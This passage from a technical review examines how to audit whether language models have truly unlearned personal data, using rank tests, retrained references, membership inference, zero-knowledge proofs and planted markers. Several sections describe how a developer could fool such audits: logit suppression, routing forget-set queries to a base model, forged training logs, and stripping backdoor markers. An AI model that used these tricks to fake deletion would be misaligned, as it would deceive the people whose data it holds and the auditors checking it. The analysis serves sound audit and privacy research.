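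Computing time is a larger problem. Each run trains a model and then unlearns part of its data, which took 45 minutes to an hour on a single graphics card with these small networks. The audit used 60 runs for each method without a certificate (50 for calibration and 10 scored). For a certified method, it used 1,100 (50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible choices, plus 100 scored runs).

Nobody will pretrain a large language model 60 times, let alone 1,100 times, to check one unlearning method. Fine-tuning is a more realistic target, since Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 60 models with a billion weights to test their metrics. Even then, the auditor must be able to run the unlearning procedure repeatedly, so a regulator who has only the finished model cannot carry out the audit. The audit also cannot establish whether the company followed that procedure when it handled the woman's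 request. Audits that use less compute compare against a single retrained model, but they do not provide a bound on ε.

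## Audits calibrated against a retrained model

An audit that compares an unlearned model with a retrained one can give the wrong verdict. Running the audit on the retrained model is a simple way to check for this. That model was not trained on the forget set, so if it fails, the audit is wrong. Two papers from 2026 do this, and in both the retrained model fails a criterion that had looked reasonable.

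### Invented facts with a known answer

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, used nonsense facts that no model could have been trained on before, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They continued training an openly available base model on Wikipedia text mixed with eight of these facts, each phrased three ways. Four facts formed the forget set and the other four formed the retain set. To make the retrained reference, they trained the same base model in the same way but without the forget-set facts.

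The retained facts make the task harder. Otherwise, a developer could go back to the base model, which was never trained on the forget set, but doing so would also lose the facts the model is meant to keep.

The paper measures knowledge as loss, −ln(p), in nats, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. When the loss rises by one nat, p is about 2.7 times lower, and when it rises by 2.3 nats, p is ten times lower. On the retained facts, the base model had a loss of 6.6 nats and the reference had a loss of 2.4.

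Yang and Yeung repeated the experiment with nine models of 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, from five families. They trained each model with five seeds, the starting values for the random choices in training, which gave 45 combinations of model and seed. They then applied several unlearning methods at several settings, producing 16 or 20 unlearned models per combination and 820 in total.

A common check compares the unlearned model's answers with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training and unlearning. Yang and Yeung used new phrasings to test the models that this check rated adequate. These models' loss on the forget-set facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than for facts never taught (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. The models therefore retained much of what they were supposed to have lost. Gupta and colleagues had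 also found that rewording brings answers back, but they did not compare the results with a never-taught level.

Methods that train on particular sentences, such as NPO and gradient ascent, mostly changed the model's response to those sentences. Between 77% and 87% of the models they produced failed the test described below, which uses new phrasings. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for instance by subtracting the change caused by learning the facts, made the model forget the facts across phrasings but damaged the facts it was meant to retain.

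### The comparison with facts never taught

An auditor usually has no retrained reference, so Yang and Yeung designed a test that does without one. It uses further invented facts, called probes, that nobody taught to any of the models. For every forget-set fact and every probe, the auditor calculates

Δ = loss of the unlearned model − loss of the base model,

using only new phrasings. The base model had learned neither group. If unlearning worked, the forget-set values should be scattered among the probe values when the auditor sorts them all by size. If the model still knows the forget-set facts, their values will cluster at the low end.

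Subtracting the base model's loss accounts for some answers being easier to guess than others. Measuring both groups on the same unlearned model also matters, because a badly damaged model has a high loss on everything, and an auditor who compared it with a healthy model could mistake that for forgetting.

Yang and Yeung then tried the test on models whose contents they knew, using a sealed set of phrasings only once. It rejected the model that still held the facts in 45 of 45 combinations and accepted the retrained reference in 44 of 45. In the main audit, which used other phrasings, it accepted the reference in 43. They also blended the weights of the two models, and the test accepted the blend more often as the reference's share grew.

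Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it because, as with TOFU's forget quality, a pass means only that the test did not detect a difference. Of the 820 unlearned models, 322 passed, but the median gap between their forget-set and probe values was still 1.93 nats. Only 28% counted as equivalent to the never-taught level under a tolerance of 0.93 nats.

### How many facts the test needs

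With too few forget-set facts and probes, a test of this kind cannot reject the hypothesis that the model has forgotten, however much the model remembers. In a ranking of m forget-set facts and n probes, the facts can occupy C(m + n, m) different sets of places, all equally likely if the model has truly forgotten. The evidence against forgetting is strongest when all the forget-set facts rank lowest. The p-value is then 1/C(m + n, m), so the test cannot reject at a significance level below that.

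With four facts and four probes there are 70 orderings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. That would be enough to reject one model at the 5% level. But an auditor who tests 20 models has to divide the 5% chance of error among them, so the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. For K models and a significance level α, the auditor therefore needs

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α,

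which is 400 for 20 models at the 5% level.

| Forget-set facts | Probes | Orderings | Smallest possible p-value | Can it reject one of 20 models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

The test rejected none of the 820 models when it used four probes, but 498 when it used 16. In 238 cases, all four forget-set facts ranked below all 16 probes, the clearest possible result. Before relying on a report that no model failed such a test, readers should check whether any model could have failed it.

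Adding probes takes little compute, because the auditor only has to run the models on them, whereas adding forget-set facts would change what the models learn and therefore the experiment. The rule also applies to a request to unlearn a single fact. At the 5% level, such a request needs 19 probes for one model and 399 for 20 models. Meeting the rule makes rejection possible but doesn't guarantee it, so the audit could still miss a small remnant of knowledge.

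### Thresholds that the retrained reference fails

Yang and Yeung originally combined the rank test with two fixed limits, both set at 0.5 nats. The first limited the loss on the retained facts. The second limited the change in predictions after a round trip, in which the auditor teaches the unlearned model the forget set again and compares its predictions on retained facts and ordinary text with those of the original taught model. A model that had lost only the forget set should return to roughly the original predictions, while damage from crude suppression should persist.

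Only three of the 820 unlearned models met all the criteria. This is weaker evidence against unlearning methods than it appears, because the retrained reference met all the criteria in only one of 45 combinations. It stayed within the limit on retained facts in 11 and within the round-trip limit in seven.

To meet the limits, unlearned models had to do better than the taught model they came from. Before any unlearning, the taught model met the limit on retained facts in only four combinations, because the models had never learned the invented facts well enough. The median loss was 1.20 nats. The taught model also failed its own round trip in 31 combinations. Most of that drift came from the extra training, since it grew with the number of training steps and three of the five families stayed below 0.5 nats when the training was short.

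Yang and Yeung therefore replaced the fixed limits with distances from the retrained reference's results. This requires retraining a reference model after all, and deciding how far another model's results may be from the reference's.

### Why independent retrainings differ

Retrainings that start from the same base model still differ, because different seeds change the order of the data and other random choices. Even with identical seeds, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and because it rounds after each addition, the totals differ slightly. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, list several standard operations in their training code that behave this way. Small differences can grow. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in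 experiments with four seeds on a model of 1.5 billion weights, results were close for the first few unlearning steps and then spread steadily apart.

Yang and Yeung measured the variation by building the reference three times for one combination in each family and comparing the results fact by fact. They used the 90th percentile of the gaps as the tolerance, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, with a median of 0.93. The highest figure, for the Qwen family, means that two models never trained on a fact can give it probabilities that differ by a factor of almost 19. A gap of 2.82 nats on one fact would then be weak evidence, although an average gap of that size over hundreds of measurements is still strong evidence.

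With these tolerances, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. Qwen models accounted for 29 of the 38. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four models passed. Tolerances that differ by family are awkward in a standard, because a developer whose training is less reproducible gets an easier test. Three retrainings are also few for estimating a tolerance, as Yang and Yeung concede.

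In those 15 combinations, the models selected using the new criteria were 0.80 nats from the reference on held-out phrasings of the forget set, while those selected using the check on trained phrasings were 5.17 nats away. The 0.80 figure is low partly because the new criteria select for closeness on these measures. The 5.17 figure is more informative because it shows how far from the reference a model chosen using the common check can be.

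Variation also affects the starting point of unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues ran TOFU with a forget set of two authors on a model with about one billion weights and five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results for individual seeds covered nearly the whole possible range. Researchers often repeat only the unlearning step, always from the same trained model. With I trained models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result is

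(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I,

where the two σ² terms are the variances due to training and to unlearning. More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. Fine-tuning another model on TOFU took about ten minutes, so at this scale cost is a poor reason for using just one.

An auditor with enough compute to retrain many models can use the variation among them instead of allowing for it with a tolerance. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) studies retrieval models, which find relevant items in a collection. It ranks the audited model's loss on each forgotten sample among the losses of models trained without that sample. To check the method's sensitivity, the researchers secretly kept 14 of the 676 identities (2%) that the model was supposed to forget. All 14 ranked among the 15 most suspicious. The check used a much larger deletion than the one planned for actual use, so it may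 overstate or understate the sensitivity there. Unlike the rank test over a pooled forget set, the method gives a result for each identity.

### The limit on certification from outputs

The sealed suite also contained models that hid the facts without removing them. To make the crudest one, the researchers left the taught model's weights unchanged and subtracted 10 from the score of each token in the forget-set answers, just before the software turned scores into probabilities. This can make a token up to about 22,000 times less probable relative to the others.

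The rank test alone accepted this model in 28 of 45 combinations, because it detects only facts that are too familiar. The distance from the reference caught most of these cases, since the answers had become less probable than they would be for a model that never saw them. But in 12 combinations the subtraction happened to leave the loss within the tolerance, and the model passed every check based on outputs. Most of the 12 involved Qwen or OLMo models, and Qwen had the widest tolerance. Yang and Yeung used the same subtraction in every combination, so somebody who adjusted it to each model could presumably pass more often. They warn against treating 12 in 45 as a general success rate for attacks.

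A second kind of hiding used a router, which sent any question that named a forget-set subject to the base model and all other questions to the taught model. Its answers about the forget set were therefore exactly those of a model that had never learned it, yet the rank test rejected it in 35 combinations. The test detected a mismatch between the Δ values for the forget set, which were exactly zero, and those for the probes, which the taught model's extra training had shifted. This was partly luck, because a router that also sent the probes to the base model would have produced no such mismatch.

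Yang and Yeung conclude that tests of outputs cannot certify unlearning against a developer who is trying to pass. Any such test has a finite number of questions, and a model can answer those as the reference would while keeping the facts available for others. They offer their audit as a test of "methods-as-produced", meaning models made without regard to the test. The argument covers tests that use only the model's outputs, lack a retrained reference and assume nothing about how the developer made the model. It does not settle what an auditor could certify with the weights, with knowledge of the training procedure, or with random or adaptive questions. According to the paper, teaching the facts to the suppressed model again would expose the suppression, because the model would relearn them at once. The revised criteria could not include that check because the researchers had not stored the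 necessary data.

### When the forgotten fact can be inferred

On TOFU, the rank test rejected all 16 unlearned models for each of three seeds. It would presumably have rejected a perfect one too, because the retrained reference had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget set, versus about 8 nats on the never-taught questions. Yang and Yeung explain that a model can infer much about the authors described in TOFU from the style of the retained ones. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an auditor without a reference can reliably pick an adequate model only if what the auditor can observe determines the reference's loss on the forget set. It does not determine that loss if the retained data may or may not reveal the facts.

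The woman's address also appears in the newspaper article, so the rank test could reject even a model retrained without the customer record. The test would be more useful for a detail that appears only in the customer record, such as her order number.

An auditor who can find the supporting evidence, here the newspaper article, can check for this in advance. Yang and Yeung put the evidence into the base model's prompt and compare its loss with the taught model's loss without that prompt. If the two losses are close, the fact can already be inferred from the retained data. In an experiment where they controlled how easily each fact could be inferred, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true value.

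The choice of probes may explain part of the trouble with TOFU. The reference model was trained on neither the forget-set authors nor the probes, so further invented authors from the same source should be about equally hard for it. A difference of six nats or more suggests that the probes were a different kind of question from those in the forget set. If so, a better comparison set might have made the test work.

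### A gate for the comparison set

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, start from the comparison set. They study fine-tuning, in which a company adapts a finished model to its own records and later has to delete some of them. For each of three seeds, they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records and treated 200 as the forget set. The retrained reference started from the same base model and used only the other 800. They used Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B as models, and ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books) as text collections. They fine-tuned with QLoRA, which leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

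The audit begins with membership inference. For each record, it divides the loss after fine-tuning by the base model's loss, then measures how well this ratio separates the forget set from records that were not used in fine-tuning. An AUC near 0.5 means no separation. Evaluators often take this as a sign of forgetting, which is sound only if the comparison records have loss ratios like those the forget set would have after a real deletion. Gulati and Wunder therefore test each comparison set on the retrained reference model first, and admit it only if the average AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55.

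| Comparison set | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, unused records from the forget set's own source | Not tested | 0.523 |

ArxivMIA passed and BookMIA failed, although the reference had never been fine-tuned on any of the 200 forget-set records. BookMIA probably failed because it was built for another purpose, to separate books that were likely in the base model's pretraining data from books that likely were not. The two groups come from different sources, so fine-tuning on 800 passages from the first group presumably made the reference fit other passages from that group better too, including the 200 in the forget set.

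When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with 300 unused ones from the same source as the forget set, Qwen's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and tested it on only one model, so they treat the result as support for their explanation in that case, not as a finding about BookMIA in general. Truncation could also explain some of the difference between the collections, because all the scored book passages were cut off at 512 tokens, while very few abstracts were.

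A check on the base model would not have revealed the fault, because the AUC before fine-tuning was about 0.46 for both collections. MUSE's privacy-leakage score would subtract the reference's AUC, but Gulati and Wunder discard the comparison. Discarding it seems safer when the reference's AUC is as extreme as 0.122, since the score then mostly measures the difference between two groups of books.

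### One model must pass every check

A model can also reach an AUC of 0.5 because unlearning has ruined it. The audit therefore measures how far the loss on the forget set has moved towards that of the retrained reference:

shift = (loss after unlearning − loss before) / (loss after retraining − loss before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the same change as retraining. To pass, a model must meet these conditions together:

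- an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 on an admitted comparison set
- a shift of at least 0.5 on the forget set
- a change in loss on the retained records of at most 20% of the change that retraining causes on the forget set
- an increase of at most 10% in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on retained and on unrelated text
- a training run without numerical failure

An unlearning setting passes only if the models for all three seeds do.

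Control runs show how much shift can occur without any deletion. Repeating the original fine-tuning with fresh randomness gave an average shift of 0.001 on ArxivMIA and −0.008 on BookMIA. These shifts are not directly comparable to the much larger gaps between retrainings in Yang and Yeung's study, because those are gaps on single facts, while these are averages over 200 records, where individual differences largely cancel out. A routine update on 200 new records, with nothing deleted, produced a shift of 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA, so ordinary maintenance can resemble slight forgetting.

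On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained reference passed every check for all three seeds. None of the tested settings of three approximate methods did. Two of the methods, gradient ascent and NPO, were combined with ordinary training on the retained records. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on retained records and diverge from it on forgotten ones. In one series of seven gradient ascent settings, four had an average AUC in the accepted range, but all four ruined the model, raising perplexity on the retained records between 13-fold and 49 million-fold.

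Averages over seeds could also be misleading. In one setting, the average shift and perplexity were both acceptable, but only one of the three models met both conditions and none had an acceptable AUC. Gulati and Wunder limit their verdict to the settings they tried and do not claim that these methods fail in general.

Their conditions are also fairly lenient about failures on individual records. Suppose unlearning worked perfectly for 185 of the 200 records but failed so badly for the other 15 that they ranked above every comparison record. The AUC would move by less than 0.04 and stay within the range, and the average shift would be well above 0.5, so the model could pass with 15 people's records intact. Gulati and Wunder describe their limits as engineering tolerances fixed before the confirmatory runs, not as a statistical test of equivalence.

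They also looked for a trace of the deletion itself. Someone who holds the models from before and after can compare the loss on each record and guess which ones the company deleted. With the retrained reference as the later model, the best two detectors had an AUC above 0.99. But if deletions are rare, many of the flags will be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 99% of deleted records and wrongly flags 0.25% of the others. With one deletion per 100 other records, about 20% of its flags are false. For the two best detectors, Gulati and Wunder project that between 37% and 79% of flags would be correct at that deletion rate. An auditor with both models can use this comparison as a check, but an insider could use it to learn that the woman had asked for her record to be deleted.

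### When the cost of retraining arises

A company that can retrain for every request does not need an approximate method. In Gulati and Wunder's approach, the company therefore retrains only for a limited set of sample requests when it validates the audit, then uses methods that need less computation for later requests. If it cannot retrain for even a few representative cases, it cannot offer the same level of evidence.

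This saves money but weakens what the company can claim. The shift condition requires the loss of a model retrained without the same forget set, which nobody has for a new request. For the woman's record, the company could measure the AUC and the perplexity, but would have to borrow the expected change in loss from earlier cases. It could then say that its method passed on similar requests, but not that her request passed the full audit. The BookMIA result suggests that the requests would have to be closely similar, because using a different source of comparison records was enough to move the reference from 0.257 to 0.523. A company would probably have to validate its method again for each new type of record and each new base model.

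The study's stated limits are its use of two small models, one fine-tuning method, three seeds and a single membership score, which other attacks might outperform. Retraining took 150 steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning, because there were fewer records. The shorter training may account for a small part of the difference between the models.

### From fine-tuned records to pretraining data

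Both audits need comparison records that differ from the forget set only in never having been in the training data. Invented facts meet this condition by design. For pretraining data taken from the web, a company would have to hold back records at random, or insert random test strings known as canaries, before training begins. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that a related condition applies to proving that a developer used somebody's text. Ranking the text among alternatives limits the rate of false accusations only if its author originally drew it at random from those alternatives, independently of the model. An auditor who collects comparison records after training can't assume they are equivalent to the forget set, because they may differ from it in date, source or style.

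Training a large model without the chosen data is expensive, but researchers can do it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models with one or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair saw ordinary web text, and the other saw the same text with added book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random whether to insert each item and how often, from once to 256 times. The whole suite took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. An unlearned model was supposed to perform on the forget set like the model that never saw the added text, with everything else unchanged. None of the three unlearning methods applied to the largest model achieved this, and they also damaged its knowledge of closely related items that it was meant to keep.

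The main comparison has only one model for each combination of size, amount of data and presence of the added text, so it gives no estimate of how much two pretraining runs on the same data would differ. Yang and Yeung's tolerances depend on that difference. To estimate it, an auditor would need several runs, or evidence from smaller models that the variation changes predictably with size.

Both audits also use the loss of the base model before it was trained on the records. For records seen in pretraining, no such model exists, because pretraining starts from random weights. A checkpoint saved just before a record first appeared might take its place, but only if the record appears once or within a short period. A canary inserted late would also be a poor guide to a record seen early, since Wei and colleagues found that text inserted only in the first quarter of training was no longer memorised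 at the end.

Finally, the tests would have to detect a record that the model has seen only once. For biographies in Hubble's largest model, a membership test based on loss had an AUC of 1.0 when the text appeared 64 times, 0.897 when it appeared 16 times, and 0.538 when it appeared once. Gulati and Wunder accept 0.538 as forgotten, so a model that had unlearned nothing would pass their membership check. The change in loss from retraining might also be too small to calibrate against, and their audit fails any model for which that change is below 0.001 nats per token. If the woman's customer record appears once among hundreds of billions of tokens, an auditor would need a more sensitive measure than either paper provides.

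## Evidence a provider can show to an outsider

Most of the audits so far require the model's weights, a retrained reference model or the means to run the unlearning procedure again, and the woman has none of these. She has a chat window and a letter in which the company says it has deleted her customer record. European law obliges the company to be able to demonstrate compliance, but to convince her, it would need evidence that she or someone acting for her can check without trusting the company. The company presumably also wants to keep its weights and everyone else's data private.

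### The same weights from different data

An inspector could not establish from the new model's weights alone that the provider left a record out of training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the same weights can come from different training data.

This is because each training step averages the weight changes computed from a small batch of documents. Suppose a model has a single weight. A batch with the woman's record might contain two documents that would move the weight by 4 and 2, for an average of 3. A batch without her record might contain two that would move it by 1 and 5, which also average 3. Someone who sees only the weight before and after the step can't tell which batch the company used.

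A company could exploit this to avoid unlearning. It would keep the old model and write a new training log that replaces every batch containing the record with other batches. An auditor who repeated the logged steps would get the same weights, or weights close enough that rounding errors could explain the difference. This is called forging. Thudi and colleagues proved that such substitute batches exist for ordinary batch-by-batch training, under assumptions about the data that they consider realistic.

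A forged log doesn't change what the model can output, so if the chatbot recites the woman's order number, that is still good evidence against the company's claim of unlearning. But the weights can't provide equally good evidence for that claim. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, and that the only claim a company can open to audit is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Certified unlearning needs an audit too, because an (ε, δ) bound describes a procedure and somebody has to check that the company followed it.

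### Proving a calculation without revealing the data

For claims of this kind, cryptographers have zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party (the prover) convince another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, and a prover with a false statement almost never can.

The statement has to refer to particular data and weights, so the company first publishes commitments to them. A commitment is a short string that the company computes from the data and a random number. It works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the contents from outside, and the company can't later claim that the envelope held something else. Software then rewrites the training calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, and the prover shows that the committed values satisfy all of them. For unlearning by retraining, the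 statement is roughly this:

The company knows data D, a deletion list b and weights w that match the published commitments, and w = Train(D without the records in b).

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, built a system that proves statements of this form. They gave every record a bit, 1 to keep it and 0 to delete it, and multiplied the record's contribution to each training step by its bit. For a linear model trained on all its records at once, each step follows the gradient

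(1/N) × Σ bᵢ × (error on record i) × (features of record i),

where N is the number of records whose bit is 1. A deleted record contributes zero. At the next request, the company must combine the new bits with the old ones so that a 0 always stays 0, which prevents it from quietly restoring a record. The calculation keeps the same form whichever records people delete, so the company doesn't have to prepare a new proof system for each request. An earlier framework by Eisenhofer and colleagues required that.

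The protocol assumes that a known group of data owners supplied the training data. The company publishes a commitment to each owner's bits, and the owner checks and signs it. The shop would probably be the owner of the customer record, so the woman would depend on the shop to check the commitment properly. If the company copied a newspaper article from the web, it may have no signed commitment for that article.

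Wang and colleagues tested two very small models, a linear regression with four features and a neural network with about 40 weights. On an Intel Core i5 processor, proving a single training step on 50 records took 0.37 seconds for the regression and 0.94 seconds for the network. The 192-byte proof took 0.2 seconds to verify, which the woman's phone could handle easily. Neither the proof's size nor the verification time grows with the number of steps.

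The prover's work grows with the number of steps. If it also grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving a single step for a billion-weight model would take about nine months on the same computer, and pretraining takes many thousands of steps. Faster hardware and newer proof systems would shorten the proving time, but the company would also have to pay for retraining from scratch.

### Batches the company cannot choose

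A zero-knowledge proof alone doesn't rule out forging. The company could retrain only on permitted records but choose which ones share a batch to steer the new model towards the old one. If one of 256 records is deleted and each batch holds ten, the company has about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ batches to choose from at each step.

Wang and colleagues remove this choice with a verifiable random function, which turns an input and the company's secret key into an unpredictable number, along with a proof that the company computed the number correctly. These numbers determine the batches. In the same example, each pass through the data then has only 26 batches, and the company can't rearrange them. Someone must also fix the function's input in advance, or the company could try different inputs until it got a convenient order.

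This makes forging much harder, but Wang and colleagues do not prove that the remaining chance of success is negligible. That chance depends on the model, the data and how close a match the company needs. For exact matches, they cite a 2023 study by Baluta and colleagues, who found forging infeasible under certain conditions, even for someone who fully controls the batches.

Random batches also don't help if the data contain a duplicate of the deleted record, or another record that moves the weights in nearly the same way. Wang and colleagues therefore have the company compare each record's gradient with the deleted record's before every update, and prove whether the two are within a set distance. For the linear regression, this proof took 0.62 seconds for a batch of 50. The company must keep the deleted record until retraining is finished to make this comparison.

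How to handle a record that fails this check is an open question. Deleting it could infringe the rights of whoever supplied it, and malicious users could file requests to remove other people's data. It is also doubtful that a duplicate always amounts to forging. If a delivery firm lawfully supplied its own copy of the woman's record, the retrained reference would exclude the shop's copy but still learn from the firm's. The check would still be useful to her because it could reveal that she has a second request to make.

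### Proving a cheaper method

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by using an approximate unlearning method and proving that it was run. The customer's phone gives this proof to the provider, whereas the woman needs a proof from the provider. In the paper, a provider has sent a model to customers' phones, and each phone has adapted it to its owner's private data. When the provider later wants the phones to unlearn part of the original training data, each phone must prove, without disclosing its adapted weights, that it did so.

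The provider first estimates how much the loss on the forget set would rise if it set a given weight θ to zero:

rise in loss ≈ −gθ + ½cθ²,

where g is the slope of that loss and c its curvature. It publishes a list of the weights with the highest values. The phone sets these to zero, which also damages what it learned from its owner, and then adjusts the remaining weights to repair the damage. The adjustment is the solution to a set of linear equations, and checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. The phone only has to prove that the listed weights are zero and that the adjustment satisfies the equations. Nothing in this calculation is random, so there are no batches to forge.

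The table gives the resources required for ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Maheri and colleagues measured the values in the first row and extrapolated those in the other two from small parts of the calculation.

| What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing 4% of the weights in the chosen layers, then repair | 2 hours | 0.4 GB |
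| One pass of gradient ascent on the forget set | 4.9 million hours | 58,000 GB |
| Full retraining and adaptation | 25 million hours | 298,000 GB |

The classifier's accuracy on the forget set fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as a retrained model's 50.1%. Its accuracy on the owner's data was 81.0% at first, 74.3% after zeroing and 80.9% after the repair. When applied to OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million weights, using computer code as the data, the method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 65.3% to 61.8%, compared with 61.5% for the retrained model. The repair recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost on the owner's data. A membership inference attack on the image classifier had an AUC of 0.502 after unlearning, but this is weak evidence of forgetting because the AUC had been only 0.54 beforehand.

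Such a proof certifies that the phone carried out the agreed calculation. As Maheri and colleagues point out, it does not show that the calculation made the model forget, which has to be tested empirically. A company could prove with near certainty that it ran NPO on the woman's record, but the model might still reveal the record under hostile prompts, as the NPO model did in Gupta and colleagues' study. A proof of full retraining supports a stronger conclusion, because retraining without a record removes its influence by definition.

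The proof doesn't establish that the old weights are gone either. Maheri and colleagues acknowledge that a copy may remain on the phone, and instead guarantee "verifiable use", meaning that later answers must come from the committed new weights. To enforce this, the provider could demand a proof with each answer. The system also assumes that the phone committed to its true starting model, and proving that could require the kind of computationally heavy proof of training that the method is designed to avoid.

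### Markers planted in the data

Data owners can also test for deletion themselves if they prepared for it before training. In a backdoor check, the owner adds an unusual trigger to their records and pairs it with a particular response. A model trained on these records tends to give that response when the trigger appears in its input, while a model that wasn't trained on them should give it only by chance. Athena (Sommer and colleagues, 2022) is an example. WaterDrum (Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the text.

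A data owner can run a clear statistical test with only prompt access. Suppose a publisher draws one of 1,000 nonsense phrases at random and inserts it into its articles. The publisher later ranks all 1,000 phrases by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never learned from the articles, the chosen phrase is equally likely to land at any rank, so it would reach the top ten by chance only 1% of the time. After asking the company to delete the articles, the publisher can repeat the test. This version requires token probabilities, which not every service provides, whereas a backdoor check can work from the model's answers alone.

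A marker is much less practical for the woman. She would have had to plant it before the shop passed on her record, and the Hubble results suggest that a phrase appearing only once may leave no measurable trace. A marker can also lead to a false accusation if someone else copied the marked text and the company lawfully holds that copy.

Markers are also weak evidence when the company is dishonest. Maheri and colleagues note that such a company can bypass backdoor checks. The owner has to identify the records to request their deletion, and those records contain the marker. The company can look for the odd phrase and train the model to stop responding to it, while keeping everything else the model learned from the records. It could also filter the phrase out of the chatbot's answers. Wang and colleagues add that forging undermines any check based on predictions, because a model trained with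 the deleted data can behave like one trained without them.

A marker is therefore better at exposing a failed deletion than at confirming a successful one. It works best when a company has been careless rather than dishonest, for example by forgetting to apply a deletion request to one of its models.

### The gap between two models

The auditability test by Tiwary and colleagues, mentioned under certified unlearning, requires no preparation before training. For each answer, the provider computes

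G = average over the answer's tokens of (ln P_original − ln P_unlearned),

where P is the probability that each model gives to the token. If unlearning makes every token ten times less probable, G is 2.3. Auditability is the AUC with which G separates forget-set answers from retain-set answers.

One study scored 11 unlearning methods on four criteria: auditability, forgetting, retention and resistance to leakage. Leakage means that an outsider can tell from the chatbot's answers alone which authors it was made to forget, for instance from refusals or repetitive text. No method met all four criteria. NPO failed only on retention and DPO only on leakage. Methods that don't directly lower the probability of the forget-set answers tended to fail on auditability.

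The verdicts match the scores for a three-billion-weight model with TOFU's 10% forget set, and they depend on that choice. SatImp, an unlearning method that reshapes the output probabilities, was also applied to the same model with the 1% forget set. The resulting model scored 0.967 for forgetting, 0.862 for retention, 0.948 for leakage and 1.000 for auditability. Judging by the scores that passed in the main comparison, it would pass on three criteria and be borderline on leakage.

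The auditability scores are also somewhat inflated, because Tiwary and colleagues calculated four versions of the gap for each method and reported the best one, which they chose using the same answers they then scored. For GradDiff, three versions gave a perfect 1.0 and the fourth gave 0.0.

When the separation is too small, a stage called GapWiden trains the unlearned model further until the average G on the forget set reaches 6, while keeping G near zero on the retain set. A G of 6 means that each token has become about 400 times less probable on average. The resulting high auditability score is hardly independent evidence, because GapWiden trains the model directly toward it. The extra training may also push the model away from the retrained reference, because many tokens in an answer are ordinary grammar or repeat the question, and a model that had never seen the record would still assign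 those tokens fairly high probability.

### When the original model keeps answering

GapWiden makes leakage worse, so Tiwary and colleagues follow it with GapVeil, which controls what users see. The original model, trained on all the data, drafts an answer. The system computes G for the draft, and if G is below a threshold, the user receives the draft. Otherwise the original model tries again, up to three times, without using the content words of the rejected drafts. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the lowest G.

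The table shows scores averaged over the 11 methods, before and after adding the new stages. The TOFU and RWKU results are for models with eight billion parameters and the largest forget set. The MUSE results are for a model with seven billion parameters. RWKU tests real-world knowledge.

| Benchmark | Forgetting | Retention | Leakage resistance | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.631 → 0.955 | 0.753 → 0.993 | 0.944 → 0.997 |
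| RWKU | 0.850 → 0.812 | 0.601 → 0.686 | 0.927 → 1.000 | 0.911 → 0.999 |
| MUSE, news | 0.575 → 0.887 | 0.569 → 0.380 | 0.769 → 0.833 | 0.846 → 0.993 |
| MUSE, books | 0.760 → 0.917 | 0.420 → 0.400 | 0.843 → 0.902 | 0.812 → 0.994 |

Retention rose sharply on TOFU because the original model's first draft usually passes on questions about retained authors, and the user receives that draft. The unlearned model is used only as a detector. On MUSE's news articles, retention fell by a third because the forget and retain sets overlap a good deal and the detector also rejected correct answers about retained articles.

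These scores do not amount to erasure, because the chatbot would still generate every answer with the weights that learned from the woman's customer record. The auditability score would not reveal this, since it measures a second set of weights that the chatbot never uses to answer.

GapVeil also does poorly on the European Data Protection Board's test of anonymity, which covers extraction from the weights. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained either set of weights might exploit the gap to extract the data that people asked to delete. They assume that both sets stay secret and advise against using the method for open models. GapVeil also needs the original model for as long as the service runs, whereas other audits of this type need it only until the comparison is finished.

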